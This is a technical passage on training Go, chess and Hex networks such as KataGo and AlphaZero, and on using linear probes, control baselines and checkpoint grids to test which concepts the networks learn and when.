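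Positions that self-play rarely reaches contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training hardly constrains either output there. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network that had handled many board sizes but became unreliable on the others after months of further training on 9-by-9 positions only. Its performance on those other sizes no longer affected the loss, so training overwrote what it had learned about them.

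Rare moves have a similar problem even in common positions. KataGo's documentation shows a position in which an older 40-block network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%, or about an eighth of a visit in a search of 1,600 simulations. AlphaGo Zero gives such moves a chance by mixing random noise, with a 25% weight, into the move probabilities at the start of each search. This in effect selects about ten moves for extra attention. But the search still drops the right move if its first evaluations are poor. If a network consistently undervalues some tactic, all the recent games will seem to confirm that the tactic is bad.

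KataGo's training includes unusual positions. According to Wu, 5% of games give Black extra moves at the start, another 5% begin with a highly unusual opening, and in 2.5% of positions the program also tries an alternative move. KataGo also plays lost games to the end, though it records fewer positions from them. AlphaGo Zero resigned most of its lost games. Test positions composed by a researcher, such as a lone ladder on an empty board, may still be unlike anything in the training data. An odd output on such a position may reflect a lack of similar training positions more than a missing concept.

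### KataGo's additional targets

The result of a Go game depends on who holds each of the 361 points, but AlphaGo Zero's value target records only the winner. If White loses because a corner group died, the target doesn't show which part of the board the network evaluated incorrectly. KataGo therefore also predicts the final owner of every point. In this example, the ownership errors would be concentrated in the corner, so the corrections to the weights would come mainly from there. Wu expects this approach to help in other tasks where the result is made up of smaller events that a network can predict separately.

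The ownership loss is

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{q} o(l,q)\,\ln \hat o(l,q)$$

where *b* is the width of the board, *l* runs over its points and *q* over the two players. The label *o* is 1 for the player who ends up with the point and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each if they share it, and *ô* is the prediction. KataGo's value loss is also a cross-entropy, with the same factor of 1.5. If the network gave the eventual winner a 70% chance, the value loss would be 1.5 × 0.357 ≈ 0.54. If it gave the eventual owner of every point a 70% chance, the ownership loss would also be 0.54. KataGo's training thus puts about as much weight on territory as on winning.

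KataGo is trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, and Leela Zero is not, so finding a map of territory in KataGo's last layers is less informative than finding one in Leela Zero's. It is more informative to study how the map forms in KataGo's earlier layers and whether the policy depends on it. Because the map predicts final ownership, a point occupied by a dead white stone inside Black's area should appear as Black's, and a point that either side might win should have an intermediate value, whatever is on it now.

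Three smaller training targets also matter for interpretation. Two concern the final score, with one rewarding a prediction of the exact margin and the other giving credit for coming close. The third is the opponent's next move, which KataGo predicts but never uses in play. If a researcher can read the opponent's likely reply from KataGo's last layers, training put that information there directly. The same finding in Leela Zero, which isn't trained to predict the reply, would be better evidence that the network looks ahead.

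KataGo's search also favors winning by more points, which changes what the policy learns. With the settings used in the first two days of training, a result ten points better than expected was worth about 0.15 on a scale where turning a loss into a win is worth 2. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, Wu's employer, credits this preference for points with making KataGo good at games it starts at a great disadvantage. For Leela Zero, a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Near the end of a decided game, its policy may appear unaffected by territory even if the network represents territory well.

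### What each measure contributed

Wu's two-day training runs, which each left out one component, also tested KataGo's changes to the search and its remaining targets. The table shows how much rating each run lost with the same amount of self-play computation, and how much longer it took to reach the same strength.

| Component removed | Elo lost | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 times |
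| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Hand-made inputs and shortcuts for ending games | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Varying the length of searches | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Forced visits and pruning | 53 | 1.25 times |

The product of the factors is about 9.1. Wu suspects this is too low because several of the gains were still growing when the runs ended. But each factor comes from a short run, and the components may not act independently.

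KataGo varies the length of its searches because training the value requires many games, each of which provides only one result, while training the policy requires long searches, since a short one rarely departs far from the network's own probabilities. KataGo initially used a full search of 600 visits on a quarter of turns and a fast search of 100 on the rest, and recorded only the positions with a full search. This averages 225 visits per move, which allows about 2.7 times as many games as using 600 every time. The policy learns to match the full search, but the value learns to predict the results of games played mostly with the fast search, so these two main outputs reflect players of different strength.

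KataGo forces a minimum number of visits to each move that the search tries at the start, so that a good move isn't abandoned after a poor first evaluation. It then subtracts the visits that PUCT would not have chosen, unless the move turned out well. This pruning keeps the network from also learning to predict the random noise, so even tiny probabilities carry information. The 0.008% move, for example, still ranked above almost every other legal move in its position. Researchers who study KataGo's policy should therefore compare the logarithms of its probabilities, which preserve such differences.

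Since 2020, KataGo has also trained more often on positions where the search result differed strongly from the network's probabilities. This gives surprising moves more influence on the current networks than their frequency in self-play alone would. KataGo's documentation lists the change among the larger improvements of that period.

### Training without tree search

Three papers from 2026 test whether the search is needed in training at all. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier finding that AlphaZero's search approximately solves a simpler problem: prefer moves with high values without departing too far from the current policy. This problem has an exact solution,

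$$\pi'(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\beta\ln p(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

where β keeps the new policy close to the old one and α keeps it from settling on one move too early. Their network predicts *Q* for every move directly, so computing the training target takes one pass and no search. On five board games, including 9-by-9 Go and Hex, the method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing ones.

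*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program for the full 19-by-19 board. Its network uses almost the same residual blocks as AlphaGo Zero but outputs a value for every move and has no separate policy. The target for a move comes from the network's own evaluation of the next position, with the sign reversed because the opponent moves next. Those evaluations are random at first, and in three attempts the outputs collapsed to identical values. Training succeeded in all three attempts that first used actual game results as targets.

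After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5 dan on an online Go server, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. This is a strong amateur level, reached without any search, but it is about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. The gap doesn't show how much search contributes, because AlphaGo Zero used far more computation and QZero was still improving when training stopped. Liu and Wang also report that life and death, ko and territory appear in QZero's play. If probes also found these concepts inside the network, that would show that a network can form them without imitating a deep search.

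Approximate value iteration, the method Boige and colleagues tested, looks exactly one move ahead. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network evaluates the resulting positions at −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 for the opponent. For the player to move, they are worth 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5, so the training target is the highest of these, 0.2. AlphaZero would instead use the result of the game as the target, which later mistakes can affect.

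In Connect Four and small-board Hex, this method's values were closer to perfect play than those of every AlphaZero network in the comparison, and all 20 training runs per game were stable. The program chose moves by looking one step ahead. It lost narrowly to AlphaZero with 512 simulations in Connect Four, averaging −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, and won clearly in Hex, averaging 0.38. Such a network may be a better subject than an AlphaZero network for a study that labels positions with a solver, because its value output is meant to estimate the same quantity as the labels.

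On 9-by-9 Go, the program was weaker than MiniZero when it looked only one move ahead. MiniZero is an AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 search simulations per move. But MiniZero became stronger when its search used the new network's values instead of its own. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves during play than for learning values. They have not tried the method on a 19-by-19 board.

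## Defining a concept and testing for it with a probe

Before training a probe for "life and death", a researcher has to turn the phrase into a label that a computer can attach to a position. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. The function for "the opponent has a group in atari" returns 1 if this is true and 0 if it isn't. Any computable property of a position meets this definition, so the hard part is choosing a function that matches what players mean by "life and death".

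### Where labels come from

Rules are the easiest source of labels. Tomlin and colleagues wrote one for each of four patterns, but even these simple rules depart from players' usage. They define an eye as a connected empty area surrounded entirely by stones of one colour. On the small board in the first section, this rule correctly identifies Black's eyes at A1 and C1, but it also identifies a white eye at H9, where Black can play and capture the stone at G9. Players call this a false eye.

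Their ladder rule marks a point if it is the last liberty of the player's own group and a stone there would leave the group with exactly two liberties. After Black starts the ladder at C6, White's extension to D7 fits the rule whether or not White has a ladder breaker at G3. The label therefore means "a group in atari can run", which usually depends only on nearby stones. KataGo's ladder input planes, as Wu defines them, mark only stones that cannot escape, and that may depend on the far side of the board. So two studies that both report a probe for ladders could be testing very different abilities.

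An exact solver can settle questions that no short rule covers, such as whether a group lives. Shih and colleagues describe its proofs as solution trees, which contain an answer to every relevant move by the opponent. However, labelling a large set of positions this way can be slow. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,363 labelled positions for each yes-or-no concept in chess. The better Go solver settled problems within a limit of five minutes each, so that many positions could take up to 175 days on one machine. Solver labels are more practical for a small test set or a small board.

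Researchers have to rely on human comments to label concepts that no rule defines, such as *sente*. Comments are the noisiest source of labels, because they can mention a ladder that nobody played and leave out an obvious atari.

Whatever their source, the labels should distinguish the mover's stones from the opponent's, as the input planes do. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes an example from Othello. Researchers trained a transformer to predict moves, and a probe with a hidden layer could recover the contents of each square with an error rate of about 2%. Linear probes also worked once the labels were changed from "black or white" to "mine or theirs".

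Let *m* be 1 if a stone belongs to the player to move and 0 otherwise, and let *k* be 1 if Black is to move and 0 otherwise. The stone is black when *m* = *k*. To identify black stones, a linear score *w*₁*m* + *w*₂*k* + *b* would have to be positive for (1, 1) and (0, 0) and negative for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the scores in each pair add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which can't be both positive and negative. So a linear probe for "this stone is black" can fail even if the network records both *m* and *k* perfectly.

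### From positions to a score

The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the label, and check it by hand on a few positions.
2. Collect positions from games, or construct them. For Hex, Lovering and colleagues built 2,500 boards per concept by placing a pattern somewhere on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. In the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's own pieces at random, so that the number of pieces did not give the answer away.
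3. Balance the classes, so that half the positions have the concept and half do not.
4. Divide the positions into training, validation and test sets, keeping all positions from one game together.
5. Freeze the network, run it on every position without search, and record the activations after each block.
6. Fit a logistic regression to each layer's activations, using the validation set to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.
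7. Score each probe on the test set and compare it with the baselines described below.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because positions from the same game can be nearly identical. Positions 100 and 101 of a Go game differ by one move, and a wall in one is almost always in the other. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the game. McGrath and colleagues drew at most 30 positions per game on average when they trained AlphaZero, because successive positions are strongly correlated. But for their probes they removed only exact duplicates and then split the positions at random, so neighbouring positions from one game could end up in both sets.

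The probe itself is

$$\hat c = \sigma(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf z + b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where **z** is the list of activations in a layer, **w** has one weight for each of them, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training has settled on the weights 2 and −1 with *b* = −1. The table shows the result for six test positions.

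| Activations | Group in atari? | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.2 | yes | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | yes | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | yes | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | no | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | no | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.1, 0.7 | no | −1.5 | 0.18 |

If "yes" means a probability above 0.5, the probe is right in four of the six cases, an accuracy of 0.67. The AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one positive and one negative example, in which the positive example gets the higher score:

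$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\sum_{j\in -}\mathbf 1\big[\hat c_i > \hat c_j\big]$$

A tie counts as half a win. Here the positive example wins in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. McGrath and colleagues report another measure, twice the accuracy minus one, which would be 0.33 here. All three numbers describe the same probe, so scores from papers that use different measures can't be compared directly.

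AUC is useful for rare concepts. The most common Go terms in Tomlin and colleagues' data appear in roughly 3% of comments. A probe that always predicted a term's absence would be right about 97% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Giving the probe a separate weight for every activation can be a handicap in Go. Suppose a channel is positive wherever a stone is in atari. To detect an atari anywhere on the board, the probe needs a positive weight for that channel at all 361 points. McGrath and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and they warn that such a probe may keep only the weights for places where the concept is most common. Another approach is to label each point separately and predict its label from the 256 activations there, using the same weights at every point.

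### Predicting the words in game reviews

Tomlin and colleagues took their comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players from 1994 to 2016. They used 9,524 games on 19-by-19 boards, with 458,182 comments that had a median length of 14 words. They picked the 30 most frequent Go terms from an online glossary and labelled each position with the terms in its comment. They also added 60 control words, of which 30 were the most common in the comments and 30 were chosen to match the frequencies of the Go terms.

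The researchers probed two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu on an online server, a solid amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play and is far stronger. For each label, they fitted a logistic regression to every layer, counting the raw board as layer 0. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data after training on the other nine. The reported score is the best layer's average AUC. The code is public in AndreHe02's *go-probe* repository, which links to the exact ELF OpenGo weights.

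| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Board patterns (mean of 4) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Terms in comments (mean of 30) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Wall" | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Cut" | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Territory" | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| "Me" (Japanese for eye) | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The Go terms were significantly more predictable than the control words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), but there were exceptions. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko". Tomlin and colleagues suspect that such words correlate with particular Go concepts.

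The patterns were easiest to read in early layers, and the terms in middle to late ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that comments describe abstractions that the network forms in its later layers. Another possible explanation is that reviewers mostly discuss which moves were good or bad, and the late layers feed the choice of move.

### What the comment scores measure

The scores depend heavily on how people write. "Eye" and "me" name the same thing, yet their scores in ELF OpenGo are 0.73 and 0.62, presumably because "me" is also an English pronoun. The gap is larger between words and patterns defined by rules. Ladders scored lowest of the four patterns, so walls, eyes and cuts must average about 0.98 or more in ELF OpenGo, while the corresponding words score between 0.65 and 0.74 in the same network. A low score for a word may only mean that reviewers seldom mention what they consider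 obvious.

High scores can also mislead. The most predictable terms, "pincer", "joseki" (a standard local sequence) and "fuseki" (the opening), all come up mainly early in the game, so a probe could do well on them just by estimating how many stones are on the board. One way to check is to shuffle the labels only among positions with the same move number. If the probe scores no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it has learned nothing beyond the stage of the game. Tomlin and colleagues report no such control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models, with position in the reasoning in place of move number. All 50 of its main probes beat the control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

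They also do not mention keeping all the comments from a game in the same fold. Each game has 48 comments on average, so a random split would put comments from nearly every game in both the training and test sets. This could inflate the score for a term like "ko", which tends to recur throughout a fight.

The comparison between the two networks is hard to interpret because their inputs differ. The imitation network receives the number of liberties of each stone and a plane for ko, whereas ELF OpenGo receives the stones in recent positions. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the gaps for "ko", "eye" and "atari". But the imitation network scores lower on "atari", even though it receives liberties directly. Perhaps the history helps because it shows when the last move created an atari, which is when a reviewer is likely to mention it.

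The imitation network's activations predicted the terms better than those of an untrained copy (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). Tomlin and colleagues report no untrained baseline for ELF OpenGo, so the study does not show how much self-play contributed to its scores. The two networks' scores correlate at 0.97, so one set accounts for about 94% of the variation in the other. Whether a probe can predict a word thus depends mostly on the word and very little on which of these two networks is probed. The study does show that probes can extract at least as much information about human comments from ELF OpenGo, which was trained without human games, as from the network trained to imitate people.

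### Separating the network's knowledge from the probe's

Fitting the same probe to the input planes shows how well it can predict the concept from the input alone. This control is especially important for KataGo because of its hand-made inputs. As McGrath and colleagues point out, no layer can contain more information about the position than the input does. They compare this to encrypting an image, which preserves the information but makes it much harder to read. If the probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network has put the concept into a form that a simple probe can use.

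Such a gain does not show that the network learned the concept in training. Leela Zero's first layer has about 14 times as many numbers as its input, and even with random weights, the extra channels give a probe many new combinations of neighbouring points. Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether this explains the gain. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studies a network that designs molecules, this control removed almost all of the apparent finding. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one for every property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The Othello result held up better, since Freeborn notes that the same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights.

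Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the fitting procedure. A probe with one weight for each of a layer's 92,416 activations can usually fit any labels on 50,000 training positions, so a perfect training score is not evidence that the layer encodes the concept. On the test set, a probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUC of about 0.5. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, cautions that a comparison that must score at chance only checks the set-up, and that a probe should also beat simple baselines such as elapsed time.

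Swapping labels between whole games would expose a split that puts neighbouring positions from the same game in both the training and test sets. The probe can then recognise the game and reproduce its borrowed labels, which raises the score. Shuffling labels position by position would not expose the problem, because it gives neighbouring positions unrelated labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this kind of swap on models that process sequences. Its control scores stayed at the level that place in the sequence alone would give, as they should.

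A probe may also memorise its answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help in predicting these labels. They call the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity:

| Probe on a language model | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
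|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate, but the 1,000-unit probe's score is much weaker evidence about the network. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

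Lovering and colleagues adapted the idea to Hex by moving the contents of every cell to another cell according to a fixed scheme. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no meaningful patterns. Probes for two ladder patterns had low selectivity, meaning they did well on the scrambled boards too. The researchers think this may be because these patterns lie along the edge and have few possible arrangements. For a convolutional network, this control should also be run on an untrained network. Scrambling separates neighbouring stones, and 3-by-3 windows depend on neighbours, so a probe could do better on the real boards even if the convolutions were random.

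Control tasks have critics, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which a probe ranked last by selectivity but first by other tests. A control task assigns a random label to each word, so a probe can learn the labels only if the activations identify the word. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

A large enough probe could work out a ladder from the stones itself, and the researcher would wrongly attribute this to the network. Limiting the probe's size reduces this risk. Hewitt and Liang's probe lost almost no accuracy when they cut it drastically, to 10 units. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

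But a probe can also be too simple. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, trained a network to compress chess positions from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen. This was still easy to read from the reconstruction, so the 32 numbers must have contained the information. A probe with two hidden layers detected it much better. So a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the same point in its review of probing.

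### Errors and importance

A probe's errors can reflect a real difference between the network and the program whose output the probe is trained to predict. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict the evaluation of Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules, from AlphaZero's activations, then looked at its largest errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search follows them to the end, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

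Even a probe that passes every control does not measure how much a concept matters for play. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this on the small, non-convolutional network in a later version of Stockfish. They trained copies of the network, each on data that excluded all positions with one concept, and had every copy play 9,000 games against the original. The copy trained without bishop pair advantages lost 21.7 Elo points, while the copy trained without knight pair advantages lost 10.0. Yet probes on the original network gave the two concepts almost the same score.

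Across six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated with the loss in Elo at 0.69. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64. Subtracting the accuracy on the copy trained without the concept raised it to 0.83, or to 0.92 with a larger probe. Six concepts are a small sample, and leaving out positions also removes whatever else the network would have learned from them. Training a new copy of a full-size Go network for every concept would also take a lot of computation. Altering the activations of a trained network, as Du did for ladders, takes much less.

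## Finding at which layer and at what stage of training a concept appears

Researchers can fit the same kind of probe to every layer of copies of the network saved throughout training. This gives a grid with one score for each layer of each copy, which shows roughly where in the network a concept becomes readable and when in training this begins. McGrath and colleagues made such grids for AlphaZero's chess network and call them what-when-where plots. Lovering and colleagues made them for a Hex program and also tested whether the program used the concepts in play.

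### Reading a grid of probes

The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same labelled positions. For each block of each checkpoint, they train a new probe to predict the label from the block's output activations. A probe trained on one checkpoint may fail on the next, because training can change what a channel represents.

The scores below are invented, but they could come from probes for working ladders in a 20-block network whose only input is the positions of the stones. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

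| | Step 0 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Block 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Block 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Block 20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The input row stays the same throughout training because the positions do, and the first column comes from random weights. These are two of the baselines from the previous section. Both are low here, so training must be responsible for the high scores elsewhere.

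In the last column, the score rises until block 10, so the blocks up to that point convert the stones into a representation from which a linear probe can detect the ladder. By block 20 the score has halved, so the later blocks have either discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

In the block 10 row, the score jumps between 16,000 and 64,000 steps. The jump looks sudden partly because the columns are unevenly spaced. The score could have risen gradually over those 48,000 steps.

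### Which chess concepts became readable

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks of 256 channels, which gives 16,384 activations per layer on a 64-square board. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's scores for features such as material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. Testing all 209 concepts at the input and after each of the 20 blocks requires 4,389 probes per checkpoint.

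The positions came from 100,000 human games. Probes for numerical concepts were trained on 100,000 positions and scored on 30,000 others by *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the predictions account for.

| Concept | Where and when a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Barely before 16,000 steps; *r*² above 0.75 after ten blocks from 64,000 steps; little change after 128,000 |
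| Being in check; capturing the queen | Increasingly over the first blocks of the trained network |
| The opponent threatens mate in one move | Increasingly through the whole network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance (which side has the better mix of pieces) | Best in early blocks of the trained network, then much worse |
| Total value of one side's pieces | Everywhere, including the input and the untrained network |
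| Difference between the two sides' totals | Only after training, and better with depth |
| Some pawn concepts, such as how many pawns stand on the colour of one's own bishop | Poorly or not at all |

Many concepts began to be readable at about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. Within the network, scores typically stopped rising after block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks choose moves or compute features outside their list. A second training run with different random starting weights produced similar grids.

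Concepts can become easier to detect in deeper layers partly because each convolution combines information only from nearby squares. McGrath and colleagues point out that early layers can reveal a threat to the queen from a neighbouring piece but not from a bishop across the board.

In the rows about the value of the pieces, each side's total and the difference between the totals are weighted sums of the input planes, so an unrestricted linear probe could read the difference directly from the input. The actual probes could not, apparently because the penalty on their weights let them use only a small part of the input. A concept that looks new may therefore be information from the input that the network has packed into fewer activations. The penalty may also explain the poor results for pawns, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece.

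### What the evaluation depends on

A readable concept may have no effect on the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore also predicted the output of the value head from the concepts themselves, with

$$\hat v = \tanh(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf c + b)$$

where **c** lists the concept values in a position and the weights **w** show how strongly each is associated with AlphaZero's evaluation. They fitted new weights for each checkpoint.

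The first version used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights relative to a pawn approached the values that beginners learn (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen). AlphaZero had learned these approximate values from the results of its own games.

The second version used six of Stockfish's scores. The weights for material and space were clearly different from zero by 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became clearly different from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grew substantially from 32,000. The timing for space is less certain than for the others, because the 2021 preprint described it as emerging late, while the 2022 journal version, which averages three training runs, lists it among the first.

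Imbalance had almost no weight and could not be read from the last block. McGrath and colleagues note that the two results are consistent. But Stockfish's material score also became harder to read in later blocks after 100,000 training steps, although material is strongly associated with AlphaZero's evaluation. A concept becoming harder to read is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use it, because the early blocks may already have combined it with something else.

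This method relates the evaluation to the position without examining the activations, so material would receive a large weight even if the network instead represented something else that usually accompanies it.

### How the openings changed

The untrained network spread its probability almost evenly over the 20 possible first moves, with an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy averaged 2.86 bits over three runs, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human play instead became more varied over time. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, almost everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

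The two histories are not quite comparable, because the human record is mostly games by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes its time as a beginner. AlphaZero also learned from games with deliberate randomness, which keeps some probability on every move.

Most of the change in AlphaZero's opening play came quickly. Four popular replies to the king's pawn opening together had 20% of the probability at the start, the share expected if all 20 legal moves were equally likely, and 80% by about 60,000 training steps. Nearly all of this shift happened after step 25,000, by which point AlphaZero had largely learned the importance of material. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed to learn piece values before it could tell good openings from bad ones. They add that the timing depends on the training settings, such as how often self-play switches to a newer network.

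Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, found a similar order by studying games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The network at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complex positions, and the one at 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. The network at 64,000 steps stood out for how well it handled king safety. It won 79 games against its predecessor, drew 20 and lost one.

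Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term strategy. The evidence for this is weaker. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the network gained 365 Elo points in games from tactical openings and 343 in games from quiet ones.

Some of what a network learns does not reflect the game. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main third moves that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs gave one move probabilities of 89% and 86%, while the remaining two gave the other move 93% and 89%. Visit counts exaggerate slight preferences, as described earlier, so chance differences early in training may produce such a split. A researcher with only one run could easily mistake the network's preference for a fact about chess.

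McGrath and colleagues caution that no value of *r*² marks the point at which a network has a concept, and that a probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Testing this by changing the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the activations instead may put the network in a state that no real position produces. Their list of concepts also leaves most of what happens in the later blocks unexplained, so *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts without human labels.

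### Testing concepts by playing them out

Lovering and colleagues studied a program trained by an AlphaZero-style method to play Hex on a 9-by-9 board. The first player can always win at Hex, and this program won 92% of its games as first player against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of that size. Its network has eight fully connected layers of 512 neurons and receives the board as a plain list of cells. The researchers examined 21 checkpoints.

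They chose nine concepts from guides for human players. Seven are useful patterns: the bridge and three larger ways to connect stones in the middle of the board, connections to an edge, and two kinds of ladder. The other two are cells that a player should leave alone. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can answer any opposing stone placed there with a move that makes it useless.

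Each concept has a long-term and a short-term version. In the long-term version, the pattern is not connected to the edges, so completing it helps but does not win the game. In the short-term version, chains link the pattern to the player's two edges, and using it correctly wins.

A behavioural test for the bridge works as follows:

1. Place a bridge somewhere on the board.
2. Link it to Black's two edges, so that it is the only gap in Black's chain.
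3. Extend White's chains up to the bridge, so that White wins if Black fails to connect.
4. Add as few random stones as a legal position requires.
5. Play White's move into one of the bridge's two cells, and check whether Black answers in the other and wins.

The researchers made 100 such boards per concept. Each board had to include a threat of losing, because the program does not favor quick wins and would otherwise fail some tests just by winning another way. In one position where three bridges guaranteed victory, it took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations.

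By the end of training, the program could use all seven patterns to win. It did worse with dead and captured cells. In tests where it played on against itself, it filled such a cell in 25% of cases.

Probes could partly detect these cells too, so being able to read a concept clearly does not guarantee that the program acts on it. But the probes were less successful on these two concepts than on the others, so the network may have missed some of the cells, and 25% can't be taken as the rate at which it recognises a dead cell and plays there anyway. In other cases it may have recognised the cell and filled it because the game was already decided. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the probe and the program failed on the same boards, which would help to separate the two explanations.

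### Search first, network second

The program began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. It passed them earlier with search than the network did alone, and the probes improved later still. Lovering and colleagues conclude that a concept first emerges through search, and that the network then learns it by training to predict the moves the search selects.

This is to be expected, because a search can find a win that is a move or two away without any concept of a bridge. The network's own score for the correct move also rose well above the average some time before that move became the highest-scoring one, which for the bridge happened about 60% of the way through training.

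Whether the network's behaviour or the probes' accuracy improved first is less certain. The researchers dated the start of learning by the first 5% improvement over the baseline, but a 5% gain in tests passed and a 5% gain in probe accuracy are different amounts of progress. The two ladder patterns are an exception, since probes could detect them easily from the start.

The network also had to learn which cells are neighbours, because its input, a plain list of cells, does not contain this information. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. The network learned this at about the same time as the patterns, although one might expect it to come first. A convolutional network has the neighbours built in, so the timings in Hex are weak evidence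 of when a Go network would learn its first patterns.

Probes detect long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term ones best in the last layers. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts need information from the whole board, and therefore more layers, or that they are represented close to the output because they determine the next move.

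Another possible explanation is that the probe detects whether the player is about to win. The examples without a short-term pattern were made by scattering the pattern's stones, which usually also breaks the winning chain, so a probe could score well this way. The last layers should contain this information because the value head depends on it.

### What the two designs can show

The chess study covers far more concepts than the Hex study and uses positions from human games, but it cannot show whether AlphaZero would play a given position correctly because of a concept. The Hex study tests this more directly, but on artificial boards and for only nine patterns. Neither study changes the activations to test for cause and effect.

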